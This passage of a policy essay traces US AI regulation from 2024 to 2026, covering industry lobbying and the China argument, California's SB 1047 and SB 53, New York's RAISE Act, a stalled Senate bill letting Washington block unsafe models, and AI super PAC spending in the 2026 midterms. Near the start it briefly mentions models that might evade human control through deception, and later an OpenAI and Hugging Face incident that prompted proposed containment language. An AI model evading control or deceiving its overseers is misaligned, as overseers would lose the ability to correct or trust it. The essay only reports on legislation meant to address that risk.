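Other safety ideas had already reached Congress through the China argument when Bordelon's article appeared. In its AI roadmap that week, which otherwise focused heavily on staying ahead of China, the Senate working group told officials to study whether on-chip security was feasible and to work out when powerful AI systems should face export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which never became law. It would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI models that make biological or nuclear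 weapons substantially easier to build, or that might evade human control through deception. The committee had thus voted to address loss of control, the most speculative of the advocates' worries and the one the coalition's lobbyists most liked to play down.

Lawmakers have since tried to oversee American developers through the Pentagon. A bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would direct the secretary of defense to set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that after Huang's testimony, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations argued for closing gaps in export controls and buying time to upgrade encryption. With cyberattacks, the safety concern and the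 China concern are nearly the same, since both are about what a rival could do with a capable model.

Bordelon's article was therefore right about the coalition's message, but too narrow if it meant that only the coalition could use it. Its item about Nvidia and the on-chip proposal was an early sign of the trouble the message would cause inside the industry. Whether talk of China displaced concern about safety or gave it a form that Congress would accept depends on the danger. Advocates got further with the security argument than they had with talk of extinction when the concern was misuse by foreign governments or knowing where the chips are. The security argument helped them much less in seeking rules on how American companies build and test their own models, which is what the licensing fight was about. None of the three bills that Scott approved would require an American developer to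 test a model before releasing it.

Export controls also cannot prevent trouble that American systems cause at home, such as an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August 2026, after the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a pending safety bill.

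## Whether industry kept its advantage

By early December 2026, two and a half years after Bordelon's article, Congress had still passed no law that requires developers of frontier models to test them for catastrophic risks or lets the government stop their release. This strongly supports the view that the lobbyists won, but two large states went ahead without Congress, and by September 2026 Republican leaders in the Senate were negotiating over a power to block models that looks much like the licences IBM had spent 2024 fighting.

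### Federal policy after the article

The Senate's AI working group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024, the same week as the article. Schumer and the group's three other senators, including Young, asked for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. They left most questions about rules to the Senate's committees and proposed no licensing scheme. That fits Bordelon's account, though the group needed Republican signatures and so was never likely to propose a new regulator.

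The next test came in California, where SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models used in riskier settings. Industry critics had made much the same argument, but it is a reasonable one that Newsom could have reached independently.

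President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirement for developers. On 11 December 2025 he signed the order against state AI laws, setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatening to withhold broadband money from those with laws the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order works through lawsuits and pressure unless Congress preempts them.

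Andreessen Horowitz had unusually good access to Trump's White House. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a senior adviser on AI policy, and Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that he had been spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. Neither fact appears in lobbying disclosures. But the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and Trump needed little persuading to do so. The order against state laws is a more likely case of influence, because party loyalty explains it less well. Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed overriding the states.

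The closest Congress came to a safety law was a 2026 draft by Senate majority leader John Thune, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters got from two Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Developers would not have to wait for permission to release a model, as they would under a licensing system. But officials could still object to a release, so the difference may be small for a company with a dangerous model.

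The negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz cancelled a markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By late September the talks had stopped, and both senators told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said this frustrated him. He also blocked a bill on government access to models before their release. A voluntary accord took its place, much as the White House commitments had taken the place of a law in 2023.

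Companies that would rather have no federal rules benefit from delay, and on this record there was a lot of it. It is less clear that they caused it. A bill that has to settle testing, blocking powers and preemption together can fail even if no one lobbies against it, and companies that badly want preemption also lose something when it fails.

### State laws and the failed moratorium

The industry's clearest defeat also came in the Senate. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, a moratorium that Andreessen Horowitz and other technology companies supported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz had championed the moratorium and voted to remove it only after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, fell apart during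 the final negotiations. But supporters needed that compromise because they could not find a majority for the moratorium, even in a Senate that Republicans controlled.

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the first. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks. It left out the first bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it.

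New York's RAISE Act was narrowed in a similar way. The legislature's version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after securing amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Developers would still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

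Neither California nor New York requires a licence, and both laws mainly require documents and reports that the leading developers can produce without much trouble. Industry failed to prevent state rules but got fairly favourable ones. Bordelon's article was about Washington, so the state laws don't contradict it. They do limit how much the coalition gained, because a developer that sells in California has to obey SB 53 even if its lobbyists succeed elsewhere.

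### The lawmakers Bordelon interviewed

Obernolte and Lieu's House task force published its final report in December 2024. It made 89 recommendations and favoured small steps through existing agencies, so both men's positions had changed little since Bordelon spoke to them. By 2026 Obernolte was co-writing bills that would pair audits of frontier developers with preemption of state laws. Audits go further than the sector-by-sector regulation he had defended in 2024, because a general-purpose model isn't confined to one sector. He can still say that he never supported licensing, because an auditor checks a developer's safety work without deciding whether the model may be released. Preemption would also give companies the single national rulebook they have been asking for, which means that much of the industry could accept the bills even if they mark a change in his position.

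Young's position is harder to trace. He was one of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium, so his vote is weak evidence of his own views. Lieu was still worried in 2026 and, judging by his record, still cautious about which law to write.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

In 2024 the coalition lobbied sitting members of Congress, and for the 2026 midterms technology executives also tried to influence who would be elected. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation and a single set of national rules, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the network's stated mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority",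 which is nearly the same argument as in 2024.

Leading the Future copied a model that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a group following this model raises a very large fund, gives money to friendly candidates in both parties, and punishes candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, intending everyone else to notice.

Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, though not all of it is direct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, while the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Still, the safety advocates now had the wealthy ally they had lacked in 2024, so "industry against safety" described the two camps even less accurately than it had when Bordelon wrote.

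The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other estimates of the total range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026). Even the lowest estimate is more than 40% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

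Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored it and also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had attacked Lasher far less. According to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), the heavy advertising seems mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. On the night he won, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Nobody has measured whether the attack on Bores frightened other candidates, which matters more for Leading the Future's strategy than the result of this race.

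Press totals for AI election spending differ because they count different things. Sataua's $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and covers AI super PACs on every side across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million from the AI safety side alone, counting both groups and individual donors, including researchers at AI companies. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) puts direct spending by the pro-AI groups at just over $29 million, excluding nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

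*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $250 million, but it combines cryptocurrency and AI money. Crypto accounts for $170 million of it, including $64 million spent in a failed effort to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of an Ohio Senate seat. The remaining amount, about $80 million, matches Sataua's total because both figures come from White's tracker.

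Taken at face value, Curi's and Rouhandeh's figures show supporters of AI safeguards outspending the groups promoting AI by a wide margin. The two counts use different methods, and the Bores race accounts for much of the safety total. Even so, in this one kind of spending, the safety side seems to have done what Yglesias had thought it absurd to expect. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million across its network, according to figures from The Intercept, Sledge's outlet, that Sataua cites. Brockman had cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, which Curi attributes partly to a revolt inside OpenAI.

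Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that most Republicans backed by either camp lost, going by Sataua's list of the closest races. The most expensive loss was Darline Graham's in the South Carolina Senate race. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that promotes data centres had spent $4.8 million on her, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

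Both camps also backed long lists of winners, but those lists are even weaker evidence. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A group can improve its record by giving a little money to candidates who are sure to win, and White accuses the crypto groups of doing this systematically.

### Why the politics shifted

The national swing to the Democrats explains most of the results without any reference to AI. In three House races, the Democrat won whether Public First had supported or opposed the Republican. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican, Scott Singer. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat, Manny Rutinel.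 *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records that Public First had put $960,000 into the Republican's primary campaign in Alabama's 2nd district. He lost too, although the district had been redrawn to favour his party. Nebraska's Senate race is a partial exception, since Pete Ricketts, a Republican whom Public First had supported in his primary, held off an independent.

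Anger over the data centres that train and run AI is the next most plausible cause of the election results. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Opposition in polls rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer, according to PBS. NPR counted more than $45 million in campaign advertising that mentioned data centres (MPR News, *Voters are fed up with data centers*, 2026), more than the pro-AI groups spent directly on candidates. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits the anger with helping the Democrats win.

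The anger was bipartisan, though. Zac McCrary, a Democratic pollster, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that data centres were one of the few issues that don't "immediately code as red or blue". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes a Wyoming Republican, Chuck Gray, who won a House primary after promising to stop data centres and calling for a federal ban. The parties differ more in Congress. Newsweek scored members from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and Rouhandeh reports average scores on data centres of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. That gap probably helped Democrats use an issue that their opponents' voters also cared about.

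Thune and Cruz were discussing a power to block models two months before anyone voted, which neither the swing nor opposition to data centres can explain. Fear of the coming election might have played a part, but people who object to noise and electricity bills were not asking for that power. Cruz said he was concerned about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. More capable models make such risks easier to take seriously, and the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face gave members of Congress a recent case to discuss. Lieu had asked in 2024 what harm a law was meant to stop, and by 2026 advocates had better answers. The evidence for this explanation is mostly the order of events, as it is for Padilla's claim about 2024, and it deserves the same caution. There is also no good way to separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of greater capabilities, because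 weak models seldom cause incidents serious enough for a hearing.

Safety money looks like the weakest of the proposed causes. Bores and most of the Republicans it supported in close races lost, and the public turned against data centres without prompting from Public First. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared politicians would stay silent if a rich and ruthless group might come after them. His side's money may have reassured a few of them, but there is no record of who would otherwise have stayed silent. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that wants stronger AI rules, said before the vote that the cycle would test whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly see that as a central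 reason. Many did lose, but their party was losing anyway that year, which made it much harder for people to see a clear link.

For the same reason, the result doesn't show support for any particular safety rule. Voters in South Carolina could reject Graham because of data centres, Trump, or the price of groceries, and the result would look the same in each case. Manhattan Democrats chose between two supporters of the RAISE Act. A person can want a moratorium on building data centres and have no opinion on auditing a developer's safety plan or giving the federal government power to block releases. Polls are also vague on this. A CNN survey in September found that more than three-quarters of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, which could be used to justify almost any bill, including one that overrides stricter state laws.

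The new majority will not be able to legislate alone either. Leading the Future correctly told Curi that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that gets them. According to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), Senate Democrats were already debating by 20 November how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress, and one senator wanted to start by creating a committee.
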